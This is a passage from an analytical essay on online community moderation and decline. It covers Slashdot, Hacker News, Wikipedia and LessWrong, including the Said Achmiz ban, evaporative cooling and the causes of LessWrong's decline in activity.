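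The members who checked these decisions agreed with 92% of them. They agreed with 94% of the decisions to raise a score but only 77% of those to lower one, so members found it easier to agree on good comments than on bad ones. These figures may overstate how well the system worked, because moderators needed good karma, which they got largely from earlier moderators, and the people checking them were Slashdot members too. The high agreement shows only that members shared a taste, and Lampe and Resnick did not have an independent sample of readers rate the comments to test whether that taste was good.

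Slow moderation was a bigger problem. Half the comments on a typical story arrived within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that eventually reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there, so much of the discussion was over before readers could pick out these comments. Bad comments were moderated faster, with a median time of 28 minutes to fall to 0 or below, compared with 148 minutes to reach 4. Part of the reason is that one moderator can lower an ordinary comment from 1 to 0, but three must each use a point to raise it to 4.

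Many good comments probably never got a high score at all, because moderators did not see them. Lampe and Resnick compared comments by their position in the discussion:

| | First fifth of comments | Middle three-fifths | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that any moderator scored | 59% | 25% | 7% |
| Median wait for the first moderation | 22 minutes | 79 minutes | 288 minutes |
| Average final score | 1.77 | 1.46 | 1.24 |

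The pattern remained after Lampe and Resnick allowed for a comment's length, its author's karma and whether the author was anonymous. This suggests that the cause was not only that late comments were worse because the obvious points had already been made. Moderators also corrected fewer mistakes where fewer people were looking. When the checkers judged a downvote unfair, another moderator reversed it 57% of the time if the comment stood at 4, but only 25% of the time if it stood at −1. By default the site hid replies that scored below 4, and moderators could use the same filters as everyone else, so a comment wrongly marked down was likely to stay down.

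Their figures contradict their claim that comments with higher starting scores got attention sooner. Comments that started at −1 waited a median of 37 minutes for a first moderation, while those that started at 2 waited 108 minutes. The results for late comments and uncorrected mistakes are better evidence of neglect.

Members had already noticed that posting early helped. Malda's 1999 page included a reader's tips for gaining karma, one of which was to post before the list of comments grew long. Another user set out to exploit such habits. In TurnKey Linux's *An experiment*, six of his seven test comments reached 5 and the other reached 4, raising his karma from neutral to "Excellent" in 48 hours. Seven comments are too few to prove much on their own, but the results fit the larger study.

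This system best suits communities where useful comments can be written quickly. Adding a fact to a news story can take five minutes, but a careful answer to a long argument may take an evening, and on Slashdot it would have arrived when few moderators were still reading. Malda's aims were modest. He told Haughey, in *Rob “CmdrTaco” Malda*, that the system existed to stop spam and trolling and to promote good comments, and that the second was a by-product of the first.

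### Slashdot's decline

Slashdot's readers moderated the comments, but paid editors still chose the stories, about two dozen a day. Digg, which opened in December 2004, and Reddit, which followed in 2005, let readers vote on the stories as well, so they could offer more links and offer them sooner. In Redgate's *Rob Malda, Geek of the Week*, Malda called Digg's choice of stories shaky and said that a stupid story was still stupid if a hundred people liked it, although he rated Reddit more highly.

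Slashdot received about 8,000 comments a day in the summer of 2003 and about 5,300 a day in 2012. By then it had changed hands several times. Malda sold it in 1999 to Andover.net, which soon merged with a Linux company that eventually became Geeknet. He resigned in August 2011. In his farewell post, quoted in *Rob Malda, aka Commander Taco, steps down from Slashdot*, he cited changes in the internet as part of the reason. Gizmodo Australia reported that he later told Reddit users he could no longer see a future for the site he wanted to run.

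The job-advertising company Dice bought Slashdot and two sister sites for $20 million in 2012. The essay *Slashdot and Sourceforge* quotes a filing in which Dice wrote off $13.5 million of their value because advertising revenue had fallen and was not expected to recover. In 2014, members revolted over a redesign, and some left to found SoylentNews. Dice sold the business in January 2016 to BizX, which later renamed itself Slashdot Media.

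Slashdot is still active. *California's Gig Drivers Just Secured Collective Bargaining Power with Newly Certified Union* (2026) is a typical Slashdot story from September. The site also runs a directory of more than 100,000 business software products. But the University of Michigan's *Rob Malda*, a profile of the founder, calls Slashdot "once-popular".

None of this suggests that reader moderation failed. Slashdot's comments were probably easier to read than those on most sites of its size. But good moderation can't give people a reason to start a discussion on a site, and Slashdot lost ground because other sites were better at finding news. Its owners then lost interest because it did not earn enough.

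### Hacker News: a dull front page and a busy moderator

Paul Graham worried about Hacker News's growth from the start. In February 2009, when the site was two years old, he wrote in his essay *What I've Learned from Hacker News* that daily visitors had risen from about 1,600 to 22,000, which was faster than he wanted. He hoped the site would never be as big as Digg or Reddit, mainly because that would dilute its character.

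Graham thought dilution was more about behaviour than about people. He believed that most people behave about as well as they are expected to, and that small offences encourage bigger ones. So he tried to stop minor rudeness early, expecting that those who enjoyed it would then go elsewhere. This fits the evidence from Reddit that newcomers copy what they find, which would mean that what is on the page when they arrive matters more than who they are.

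Graham also tried to put off the wrong people before they joined, whereas NoSleep's moderators had to deal with a crowd that Reddit's administrators sent them. He kept the design as plain as possible and discouraged dramatic headlines, so that new visitors would leave unless the ideas interested them. Under the site's guidelines, users can submit anything that satisfies intellectual curiosity, but most stories about politics, crime, sport and celebrities are off-topic.

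But votes alone would not have kept the front page dull. Graham's "fluff principle" is that on a site where users vote, the links that are easiest to judge will take over unless somebody prevents it. A reader may need half an hour to decide whether a mathematical proof deserves a vote but only a few seconds to judge a cartoon, so the cartoon collects votes faster even if every reader would say that the proof was more valuable. People will also vote for an angry headline without reading the article.

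The site therefore adjusts the ranking. According to Hacker News's FAQ, a story's position depends on votes and age, and also on user flags, software that detects abuse or demotes overheated discussions, penalties for particular accounts or websites, and action by moderators. In the commonly quoted formula, a story's score is inversely proportional to $(t+2)^{1.8}$, where $t$ is its age in hours. Halving the score therefore has the same effect as multiplying $t+2$ by $2^{1/1.8}$, or about 1.47. If one of these adjustments halves the score of a ten-hour-old story, the story drops to where it would otherwise have been after 15.6 hours. It leaves the front page sooner, but it stays on the site and people can keep discussing it.

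Hacker News members gain some powers as their karma grows. They need a little karma to flag a post and about 500 points to vote a comment down. Nobody can vote a story down. Karma does not improve the ranking of a member's own posts, so newcomers' links compete on equal terms with those of the oldest members. On Slashdot, by contrast, high karma gave members a better starting score, and on LessWrong it gives them heavier votes. A setting also lets Hacker News members see posts that moderators or software have killed. Graham thought this would keep the moderators honest and let users check that they were.

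Daniel Gackle, known on the site as "dang", has led moderation since 2014, and Tom Howard joined him as a public moderator in 2025. Much of the work is writing to members, and Gackle has posted thousands of replies telling them which guideline a comment broke and asking them to stop, usually well before any ban. The moderators also look for good submissions that went unnoticed, and give them a second chance on the front page or invite the author to repost them. This directly addresses the problem of buried posts, which Lampe and Resnick found among Slashdot's comments, but it depends on someone having time to look.

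The moderators have put the readership at several million people a month, so a very small staff can evidently run a large discussion site. Votes and flags help by handling the ordinary cases. But relying on so few people is risky, because their penalties are mostly invisible and they work for an investment firm whose companies the members often discuss. Gackle's stated policy is to intervene less than usual when a story criticises Y Combinator or a company it has funded, though outsiders can only partly check whether the moderators follow it.

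Hacker News has also survived partly because of its owner, as well as its moderation. Y Combinator gets job applicants and attention from programmers through the site, so it has good reason to fund it even if it never makes a profit, whereas Slashdot had to satisfy owners who wanted advertising revenue.

### The argument for acting early

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for strict moderation in April 2009, within weeks of LessWrong's opening. His essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* argues roughly as follows:

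1. Anyone can enter an online community or leave it, so it must stay enjoyable to survive.
2. A foolish newcomer makes it less enjoyable, especially one who is just articulate enough that the regulars feel they have to reply.
3. The place then attracts fewer good newcomers. More fools arrive and talk to one another, and the members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave.
4. A community can prevent this by removing or voting down bad contributions.
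5. Its members hesitate because they think of this as censorship and dislike giving anyone power over the others.
6. So communities usually act too late, and members should support their moderators and vote down bad comments without worrying so much.

Yudkowsky thought people picked up their dislike of censorship in universities, where it does little harm. A university doesn't need to silence many fools because it has already kept most of them out with fees, admissions and grades. An open forum doesn't have these barriers, so its members have to keep fools out themselves.

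The first premise is hard to dispute. There is also good evidence that some defence is necessary. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) describes how the *Los Angeles Times* invited its readers to edit an editorial on the Iraq War in 2005. The editorial was opened to readers on a Friday, and by Sunday vandals had filled it with obscenities and pornography. Wikipedia also let anyone edit, but it had people and rules to deal with vandals.

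The argument is weaker where it assumes that members can recognise a fool. A beginner who has misunderstood something can look just like one, and so can an expert who disagrees with everyone else. Yudkowsky guessed, without giving data, that when people want to vote down a comment but worry about being unfair, the comment is bad at least nine times out of ten. On Slashdot, other members disagreed with 23% of the decisions to lower a score, even though the moderators had few points to use and knew their decisions might be checked.

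Yudkowsky also wrote that any community with seriously abusive moderators was probably not worth saving. That view makes it too easy to ignore the harm that moderators' mistakes can do. A strictly run forum for players of the game *World of Warcraft* had kept up its standards for six years when one of its moderators wrote about it on LessWrong. By then, discussion of anything that could not be measured had almost died out, and the forum relied on a few dozen people who were hard to replace. Strictness was probably not the only cause, since the players had also solved most of the problems they came to discuss. But the forum had followed something close to Yudkowsky's advice, and its moderators wondered whether this was the community they had meant to create.

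### How Wikipedia's defences drove off good newcomers

Wikipedia provides better evidence of the harm strictness can do. The number of active editors on the English edition grew quickly until 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) investigated why in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*. They judged samples of newcomers by their first edits to separate those trying to help from vandals. The share of well-meaning newcomers had not fallen enough to explain the decline, but Wikipedia's treatment of them had changed.

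As Wikipedia grew, its editors built software to protect it. Some programs undid suspicious edits automatically, and others let a volunteer reject an edit and send a standard warning with a click or two. These tools were good at stopping vandalism, but they also helped end Wikipedia's growth by making it easy to reject clumsy but useful contributions from people who didn't know the rules. Halfaker and colleagues found that well-meaning newcomers whose early edits were rejected were less likely to stay, and that such rejections had become more common. The rules had also become harder to change, particularly for newer editors.

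In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline"*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) checked whether this was peculiar to Wikipedia by repeating as many of the tests as their data allowed on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom. Most of these wikis were much smaller than Wikipedia, and they covered subjects such as games and television series. The results were similar. Newcomers whose work other editors rejected were less likely to continue, and rules became entrenched over time.

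Both studies are observational, so the newcomers whose edits were rejected may have been less careful or less interested to begin with, and might have left anyway. But the same result appeared on so many wikis that one bad decision at Wikipedia is unlikely to explain everything. The result also exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument that fools drive good members away, because he doesn't count the good newcomers who leave after being treated as fools.

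Wikis may be more prone to this than forums. An encyclopedia article has only one current version, so editors have to accept a bad edit or undo it. A forum can leave a poor comment where it is and show it to fewer people. Slashdot did this, and officially advised moderators to concentrate on promoting good comments. They followed that advice, raising the score in 79% of their decisions. A newcomer whose first comment stays at a score of 1 may be disappointed, but that is less discouraging than a warning.

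### The ban of Said Achmiz

LessWrong's most disputed moderation decision concerned Said Achmiz, who had been a member since the site's early years. He helped create both a site that hosts Yudkowsky's early essays and GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read LessWrong. A moderator wrote in 2023 that nobody outside LessWrong's staff and Yudkowsky's research institute had done more to keep LessWrong alive. But Achmiz also attracted more complaints than almost anyone else. Arnold (2023) reported in *moderation notes re recent said duncan threads* that the staff had spent hundreds of hours deciding how to moderate him and another member, Duncan Sabien.

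In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned Achmiz for three years. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, 2025) describes a pattern in Achmiz's comments. Achmiz would post a short question or criticism that implied the author had been careless. The author would write a long answer, and Achmiz would find it inadequate. After another round or two, the author would ask what standard Achmiz was applying, and he would reply that he was only discussing the subject, not judging anybody. The author would then give up, and might never post again.

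Habryka objected to the time authors spent answering criticisms, though he did not claim that the criticisms were usually wrong. He guessed that answering a critical comment properly takes about five times as long as writing it. On that estimate, ten comments that each took ten minutes to write can take more than eight hours to answer. He thought votes made this worse. Many people vote on the first comment in a discussion, and they seldom vote down a question. Only a few very active members are still voting three or four replies later, so an author may mistake half a dozen people for a hostile majority. Habryka had not looked at who cast the votes, and said he was not confident about this part.

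Habryka argued that authors felt unable to ignore Achmiz, even though they were free to. In 2020 Achmiz had written that readers should assume an author was ignorant if the author did not answer a simple request for a definition or an example. The moderators had also tried milder measures. They warned him, limited him in 2023 to three comments per post per week for three months, and encouraged authors to ban him from their own posts. Achmiz then publicly criticised authors who did.

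Habryka also used an argument from the economics of crime. If an offender gains $g$ from an offence and the chance of getting caught is $p$, a punishment $P$ deters only if $pP > g$. If moderators can prove one offence in ten, the punishment must exceed ten times the gain. Veiled hostility is harder to prove than open insults, so he concluded that it calls for harsher punishment. But the formula assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an offence and that the only difficulty is catching offenders. Here the difficulty was deciding whether a comment was hostile. When moderators are likely to misjudge, harsher punishment also does more harm to innocent people.

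In May 2026, a friend of Achmiz who has more than 100 posts on LessWrong published the fullest reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, which makes several objections.

The most basic objection is that LessWrong cannot force people to improve their arguments unless somebody points out what is wrong with them. Habryka had himself written that the site was both unusually good at exposing bad ideas and often unpleasant to write for. His critic replies that the unpleasantness comes with exposing bad ideas. On this view, Habryka should have asked whether the criticisms were correct. One of Habryka's examples came from a discussion in which Achmiz doubted that a post about yeast had taught readers enough to make good bread or cider. That was a relevant point about the post, and Habryka had praised another of Achmiz's comments in the same discussion and suggested turning it into a post.

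The critic also checked the claim that Achmiz had discouraged many leading authors. Habryka had named Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among them. Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and remembered no personal experience of him, but trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they may have had around 2019. Falkovich had written in 2018 that he had once found Achmiz disagreeable but had come to see this as a good thing. Five other authors did complain publicly, and one of them, Sabien, had withheld a post because of Achmiz. But two of the five opposed a site-wide ban or thought bans by individual authors would be enough. Habryka answered that he would have made the same decision without complaints from prominent authors, because he had seen enough of Achmiz's comments himself.

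This exchange weakens Habryka's case but doesn't refute it. "Many top authors" looks like an exaggeration. But people who stop posting because of a critic seldom announce it, so public complaints probably undercount them, just as the interviews about NoSleep probably missed the members whom growth had driven away.

Another objection is that the ban was unnecessary, because eight members had already used LessWrong's tools to keep Achmiz off their posts. Those tools work well for established authors but do little for beginners. An author needs 2,000 karma to ban someone from a front-page post, which a newcomer wouldn't have. Newcomers also wouldn't know that most members felt free to leave such questions unanswered. If the Wikipedia research applies here, they are the people most likely to leave because of early rejection.

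That research therefore supports the ban in one respect, although people usually cite it against strict moderation. Questioning every weak claim is also a form of quality control, and it can discourage newcomers as much as software that rejects their edits. The moderators restricted one person's speech in the hope that more people would write.

Whether they were right depends partly on whether other members will do what Achmiz did. He said he asked for examples and definitions because nobody else was asking. If that is true, more vague posts will now go unchallenged. If other members take over, the site may keep most of the benefit with less irritation. One commenter on *Banning Said Achmiz* argued that clear and honest criticism does not require rudeness, and that people who think otherwise lack the skill. Arnold, who had moderated Achmiz for years, thought Achmiz's first comment or two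 on a post were usually worthwhile and the trouble came in the long disputes that followed. A permanent limit of two comments per post might therefore have kept most of the value, although Achmiz's behaviour improved for only a few months after the temporary limit in 2023.

LessWrong's overall activity isn't enough to settle the question. Habryka feared that this style of commenting could have killed the site if moderators had not resisted it. But the site recovered after 2017 while Achmiz was still commenting, so he can't have been that destructive, at least with moderators pushing back. Activity since the ban will be just as hard to interpret because the site has received so many AI-written submissions. It would be more useful to compare similar posts from before and after the ban, and count how often somebody asks for an example or a definition and gets a useful answer. It would also help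 to check whether new authors who receive a critical comment are now more likely to write a second post.

The ban probably protected some authors, and a site with thousands of members can manage without any one critic. The larger danger is that other critics will become more cautious. Habryka wrote that he had similar concerns about a few other members and expected to refer to the decision in future disputes. He also decided against appointing independent judges, preferring to take personal responsibility. That makes decisions quicker and shows members whom to blame, but critics have to guess how far one person will let them go.

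## Evaporative cooling: how the departure of some members makes others leave

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that a group becomes more extreme when its doubters leave, even if nobody who stays changes their mind. He called this evaporative cooling and gave it as a reason to be slow about removing people, though two years later he urged LessWrong's members to act early against bad contributors. Other writers later used the phrase for the idea that a community's best contributors leave first, which lowers the average quality and gives the next best a reason to follow. The two ideas can lead to opposite advice, since the risk of losing doubters is a reason to tolerate difficult members for longer, while the risk of losing the best contributors may be a reason to remove whoever annoys them. Both ideas differ from dilution, which requires newcomers but can happen even if nobody leaves.

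### When the doubters leave

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes its name from a method of cooling trapped atoms. Physicists let the fastest atoms escape, and because each one carries away more than its share of the energy, the average energy of the rest falls. Yudkowsky thought something similar could explain why some cults become more fervent after a prophecy fails. He suggested that the membership might change, because the first people to leave are probably those who already had doubts, and they had been restraining the others. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people who have given away their property because they expect a flying saucer can't admit that they were wrong, so they convince themselves to believe more strongly.

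Suppose a group has ten members, who are 55%, 60%, 65% and so on up to 100% sure of its doctrine. Their average is 77.5%. If the three least certain members leave, the average rises to 85%, although nobody is surer than before. Those who stay then hear fewer objections, so they may become surer.

Yudkowsky's evidence in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* is thin. He cites a single member who left a flying-saucer cult as soon as the saucer failed to land. The story comes from the book *When Prophecy Fails*, and critics have since challenged its account of the cult. His best example is a mailing list he belonged to about using technology to enhance human beings. A few social democrats insulted every libertarian on the list. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and opinion on the list moved well to the left without anyone having won the argument.

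Yudkowsky concluded that a group should expel someone only well after expulsion first seems justified. If it expels its most extreme dissenter, a milder one becomes the most extreme and may be expelled next. He was especially wary of expelling articulate troublemakers, because they make milder disagreement look reasonable, though he admitted that this theory hadn't served him very well in practice. The theory fits the ban of Said Achmiz fairly well, because the ban left LessWrong's next most persistent critic more exposed. But Yudkowsky also thought that technical groups sometimes had to exclude pleasant people who didn't know the subject in order to get any work done.

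### When the best contributors leave

Xianhang Zhang's *Social Software Sundays #2* (2010) credited Yudkowsky with the term but described a different process. In Zhang's version, if anyone can join a community, the people with the most to gain are those below its average. The most valuable contributors gain the least and eventually decide the community isn't worth their time. When they leave, the average falls and the next most valuable members become dissatisfied. This continues until the only people left can't tell that the group is mediocre. Ribbonfarm's *Warrens, Plazas and the Edge of Legibility* (2010) replied with a version based on status, in which the highest-status members leave and so lower the average status of those who stay.

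In Zhang's account, cooling starts with dilution, as newcomers lower the average quality before anyone leaves. But it can also start without newcomers, for example when a few good writers leave because they find something better to do.

Some of Zhang's remedies resemble what Hacker News did. One is to make a place unattractive to people who don't care about its subject. Zhang's example was BayCHI, a group in the San Francisco area that had maintained its standards for about 20 years, largely because its talks were too specialised and unglamorous to attract people without an interest in the subject. Others are to give valued members special roles and to divide a community into small spaces, so that nobody has to deal with all of it. Zhang thought that as Facebook grew 500-fold, the experience of using it became only about half as good, because each user saw just a small part of it. These are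 one person's impressions, from a series of essays that each took a few hours to write.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that good writers care about the average member. A lecturer doesn't resign just because her students know less than she does, and a writer may enjoy a large audience of beginners. Voting also hides many bad posts, so what members read can be much better than the average post. Many good writers probably care more about a few peers, in which case cooling could be more sudden than Zhang suggests. If three friends each stay because of the other two, all three may leave when one takes a demanding job, even if the average member hasn't changed.

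### Loyalty and the point where cooling stops

The economist Albert Hirschman had described a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a company, a school or a government can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, so voice has more time to work. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the most effective at complaining and also the first to leave. When such parents move their children from a state school to a private one, for example, the state school loses the people who would have pressed hardest for improvements.

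This adds an important point to Zhang's account, because departing members also take away some of the community's ability to repair itself. It applies to Yudkowsky's version too, since a group whose doubters have left no longer hears their objections. Leaving is also unusually easy online, because nobody has to move house or find a new school, and a dissatisfied writer can start a blog in an afternoon.

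A small example shows why loyalty matters so much. Ten members have quality scores from 1 to 10, and each leaves if their score is more than 2 points above the group's mean:

| Round | Scores of members | Mean | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 8, 9 and 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 to 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 to 5 | 3 | nobody |

The group loses half its members and then stops shrinking. If members are more loyal and tolerate a gap of 3 points, those with scores of 9 and 10 leave first, then the one with a score of 8, and the group settles at seven members with a mean of 4.

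In general, a group with scores from 1 to $n$ has a mean of $(n+1)/2$, so its best member is $(n-1)/2$ points above the mean. If $T$ is the gap that members will tolerate, departures stop when

$$\frac{n-1}{2} \le T, \quad \text{or} \quad n \le 2T+1.$$

Each extra point of tolerance therefore keeps two more members. With a tolerance of 4.5, all ten stay.

Now suppose that five newcomers with a score of 2 join those ten loyal members. The mean falls from 5.5 to 4.33 before anyone leaves. That is too low for the members who score 9 and 10. When they leave, the mean drops to about 3.54, but nobody else follows. The group has grown from ten members to 13, so it would look healthier by member count, although it has lost its two highest-scoring members.

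### Losing members on Wikipedia

Qin, Salter-Townshend and Cunningham (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship between Membership Turnover and Productivity in Online Communities*, studied 891 WikiProjects, groups of Wikipedia editors who look after articles on one subject, such as medicine. For up to 35 quarters per project, they compared the number of members who had stopped editing with the amount of work the project did.

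Projects with higher turnover got less done, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the number of members and articles. Their estimate implies that ten extra percentage points of turnover went with about 2% fewer edits. Part of this link comes from the method, because the researchers counted members as having left if those members made no edits to the project's articles for a quarter.

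They also examined whether it mattered who left. They linked members who had edited the same articles and measured how much each person connected others who would otherwise have had little contact. On average, the leavers scored only 0.29 times as high as the project's members overall. So the people who left were usually marginal, the opposite of what the quality version of cooling predicts. But well-connected editors are not necessarily the best ones, and quarters in which nobody left may have lowered the figure.

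When better-connected members left, output fell, particularly in projects whose members often worked on the same articles, but it rose again when losses were very high. Qin and colleagues suggest that projects with such high losses had never built strong relationships, so they had less to lose. This rise probably depends on few observations, since most recorded losses were far below the maximum.

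The study doesn't show that one departure causes another, which is the central claim of evaporative cooling. Some turnover is normal, and about 60% of people who register on the English Wikipedia are active for only a day. Qin and colleagues also cite research on companies suggesting that the remaining staff can be happier once the most dissatisfied have gone. A forum probably suffers more than an encyclopedia from losing the same number of people, because Wikipedia's articles are still useful after their authors leave, while a forum needs somebody to keep the conversation going.

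### How LessWrong emptied

LessWrong declined slowly at first and then steeply. *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, a member's analysis from 2014, found that the number of posts in the site's Discussion section had been falling since 2011. *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* (2017) counted 52.2 million page views over the whole period, with traffic in general decline from early 2012. *Data Analysis of LW*, a later analysis by the site's staff, found that most measures had peaked around 2011 and then held steady or slipped slowly until 2015. The steep fall came between 2015 and 2017, and by the end of it no new people were commenting.

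Commenting declined more than posting. In the discussion of *History of LessWrong some data graphics*, a collection of charts from 2018, one long-time member remembered getting hundreds of comments a day and writing software to keep up with them. The number of commenters stayed low even after the 2017 relaunch revived most other measures.

According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Two*, which covers a survey of the wider community, 642 of about 2,000 respondents had posted on LessWrong at some time, and 310 of those had written nothing there for more than a year. Only 24 respondents had commented more than once a week over the past year, and 84.6% had not commented at all, but these figures make the loss look larger than it was because most respondents had never written anything on the site.

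Many core contributors stopped posting around 2013, according to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*. Yudkowsky concentrated on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Luke Muehlhauser, another prolific writer, became its director in 2011. Scott Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Michael Vassar took some members with him to MetaMed, a medical research company, and others were busy with workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. One of LessWrong's developers thought Alexander's move had by itself held down the average number of comments per post, because his posts drew so many.

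The order of events fits evaporative cooling, since the core contributors left about two years before everyone else stopped coming. Some direct evidence also suggests that their absence drove others away. In the 2014 discussion, one member complained that all his favourite writers had gone and that he had to look elsewhere for their work. In the survey two years later, 978 people said they had left, and 762 of them would consider coming back, sometimes with conditions that the survey's organiser summed up as better content. Readers were waiting for the return of good writers, who had little reason to come back to a site without an audience.

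But most of the core contributors seem to have left because they had found work they thought more important, or wanted a blog where nobody would tell them that a subject was off-topic, rather than because the other members were not good enough. Two comments fit Zhang's account well, though two comments are little evidence. One commenter knew a member with some of the site's most popular posts who had deleted his account, apparently because he felt that his thinking had moved beyond the level of the discussion. Another commenter on *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* thought that influential people around MIRI seldom read the site, and that spending time there marked a person as a follower.

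Karma scores don't show whether quality fell. The average score per post in the Discussion section was fairly steady, but the member who calculated it left out posts with a score of zero or less, and scores depend on the voters as well as the posts, as they did on Reddit. To test for evaporative cooling, researchers could compare pairs of equally good writers to see whether one became more likely to leave after the people they usually talked to had gone.

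### Mass downvoting and an unanswered request

Some members left because someone was trying to drive them out. *Prevent retributive serial downvoting* (Happy Camel, November 2012) reported that anyone could go through an opponent's entire history on LessWrong and downvote every post and comment. Seven months later, someone else was still asking Yudkowsky how he wanted to deal with this.

In June 2014 an investigation found that a member called Eugine_Nier had downvoted more than half of another member's comments. Kaj Sotala, the moderator who took up the case, was unsure what to do and explained in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?* that the job had come with instructions only to fight spam. After consulting the community, Sotala banned Eugine_Nier in July, about 19 months after the original report.

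In the replies to *[moderator action] Eugine_Nier is now banned for mass downvote harassment*, members described the effects of mass downvoting. One target had received 26 times as many downvotes from Eugine_Nier as from the next most hostile voter. A second said that seeing her karma fall had put her off visiting the site. A third had moved to Facebook and didn't expect to come back, though she also disliked Eugine_Nier's comments and preferred Facebook's friendlier tone. Somebody other than Eugine_Nier had cast most of the downvotes against a member whose karma dropped from more than 1,200 to −80, and that voter apologised and got a warning.

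Several people thought banning Eugine_Nier was a mistake. They found some of his comments valuable and wanted the moderators to stop him from voting but let him keep writing. At first, LessWrong's software blocked him from posting but not from voting. He later returned under a series of new names.

Research on other sites suggests that downvotes do not always drive people away. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied four news-commenting communities and found that people whose comments got bad ratings went on to write more, and that what they wrote was worse. On LessWrong, the targets seem to have written less. This may be because they were established members who had enjoyed the site, and because they could see that the votes had little to do with the quality of any particular comment.

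Mass downvoting was probably a small part of LessWrong's decline. The number of posts had been falling since 2011, a year before the first report of it, and the moderators identified only a handful of targets. The slow response to these reports may have done more harm than the votes. In Hirschman's terms, members had used voice (complaining) and nobody had answered, which made exit (leaving) more attractive.

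The ageing software had a similar effect. LessWrong ran on code adapted from Reddit, and according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, it had no full-time developers before 2017, only volunteers. The software can't be the main explanation, because the site had grown quickly with much the same code. But blogs and social media were improving while LessWrong's software was not, and a member who wanted something fixed might have to wait years.

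### Other explanations for LessWrong's decline

Yudkowsky had written most of the Sequences, the long series of essays on which he founded LessWrong, by 2009, and the site kept growing for about two years. Finishing them therefore doesn't explain the site's decline very well, though some people thought it did. The end of his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry thinks like a scientist, fits the dates better. He began publishing it in 2010 and finished it in March 2015, at about the time LessWrong's steep decline began. In the 2016 survey, 26% of respondents had found LessWrong through the novel, more than through any other route. Its ending may help to explain why new commenters disappeared, which evaporative cooling explains less well and dilution can't explain at all.

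Many core contributors left because of jobs, but that probably doesn't explain why the far larger number of ordinary members left. When members left to work on AI safety, as Yudkowsky had hoped they would, their departure was a sign of success. One member wondered whether a website that taught people to succeed was bound to destroy itself, since successful people would have less time to argue online.

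Local groups were another alternative to the site, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the most active members had moved. They could talk at home or at parties, so they had less need to write for strangers. But these groups were also too small to explain the whole decline. Only 216 people in the 2016 survey described themselves as active in LessWrong meetups, and 77 of them were also active on the site. By comparison, 832 were active on Slate Star Codex, where comments had risen sharply in 2014–15, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*.

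These explanations are compatible with evaporative cooling, which needs some initial departures to begin. Most likely, jobs, friends and personal blogs drew away the core contributors, and their absence gave other members less reason to stay. Then newcomers stopped arriving, so nobody replaced those who had left. If so, Zhang was right that departures can lead to more departures, but probably wrong about what usually starts them. LessWrong's staff also found after the relaunch that many of the old core contributors were still reading the site but rarely wrote.

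### Did the people who stayed become more extreme?

LessWrong shows little sign of Yudkowsky's version of cooling, in which the doubters leave first and the remaining members agree with one another more. Many of the people who left were among the strongest believers in the site's ideas, and they left to act on them. In 2014 a member complained that people on LessWrong no longer shared his outlook on ethics, knowledge or politics, though nearly everyone had when he joined. He admitted that he might be remembering the past too fondly. In the 2016 survey, 31% of respondents wanted a successor to the site to focus less on AI, and 13% wanted it to focus more. The survey included people who had left, so it is a poor test of the remaining members' views, but it doesn't suggest a community of hardened believers.

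A group can also become one-sided without losing any members. The economist Philip Trammell has described how this happens when people decide for themselves how long to study an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true. People who find the first arguments weak usually stop there, while those who find them convincing go on to the next round. This repeats until most of the people who know the subject well are believers. It can happen whether the claim is true or false.

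Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, and each step convinces 80% of the people who hear it. If 1,000 people begin, 200 drop out at the first step and 160 at the second. About 410 hear all five steps, and 328 of them accept the conclusion. Believers can then truthfully say that 80% of those who heard the whole case agree with them, and that most people who considered the step a particular sceptic objects to accepted it. But about two-thirds of the original 1,000 rejected one of the steps.

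Trammell's argument explains why "you haven't engaged with the arguments" is a weak reply to a sceptic. The sceptic may have stopped reading because the early arguments were bad and the later ones didn't seem worth the time. In Yudkowsky's account, a shock drives doubters out of a group they have already joined, whereas Trammell's sceptics never join, so the group doesn't notice that they are missing.

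Readers of Trammell's essay have made two further points. First, a small group with strange views may still be right. In fields such as mathematics and theoretical physics, a few exceptionally able people may understand something long before others can, and an outsider will find it hard to tell them from people who have merely selected one another. Second, a weak early argument can protect the rest of a belief system. Some fraudsters send emails so implausible that only the most trusting people reply, which saves them from wasting time on anyone who would see through the fraud later. Similarly, a group with one absurd belief or an unpleasant leader may hear fewer objections to everything else, even if nobody planned it, because the people who would have objected have lost interest.

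The same selection affects a claim's opponents. People who spend years studying the case against AI risk are probably those who found the first objections convincing, so counting experts on that side doesn't help much either. A fairer test would be to choose people at random and pay them to study both cases to the end.

Many people already liked how one of LessWrong's two best-known writers thought when they arrived at the site. In the 2016 survey, 38% of respondents had found it through Yudkowsky's novel or Alexander's blog. This would have kept opinions on the site fairly similar even if no doubter had ever left.

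## Dispersal: blog networks, and the writers who left LessWrong for their own sites

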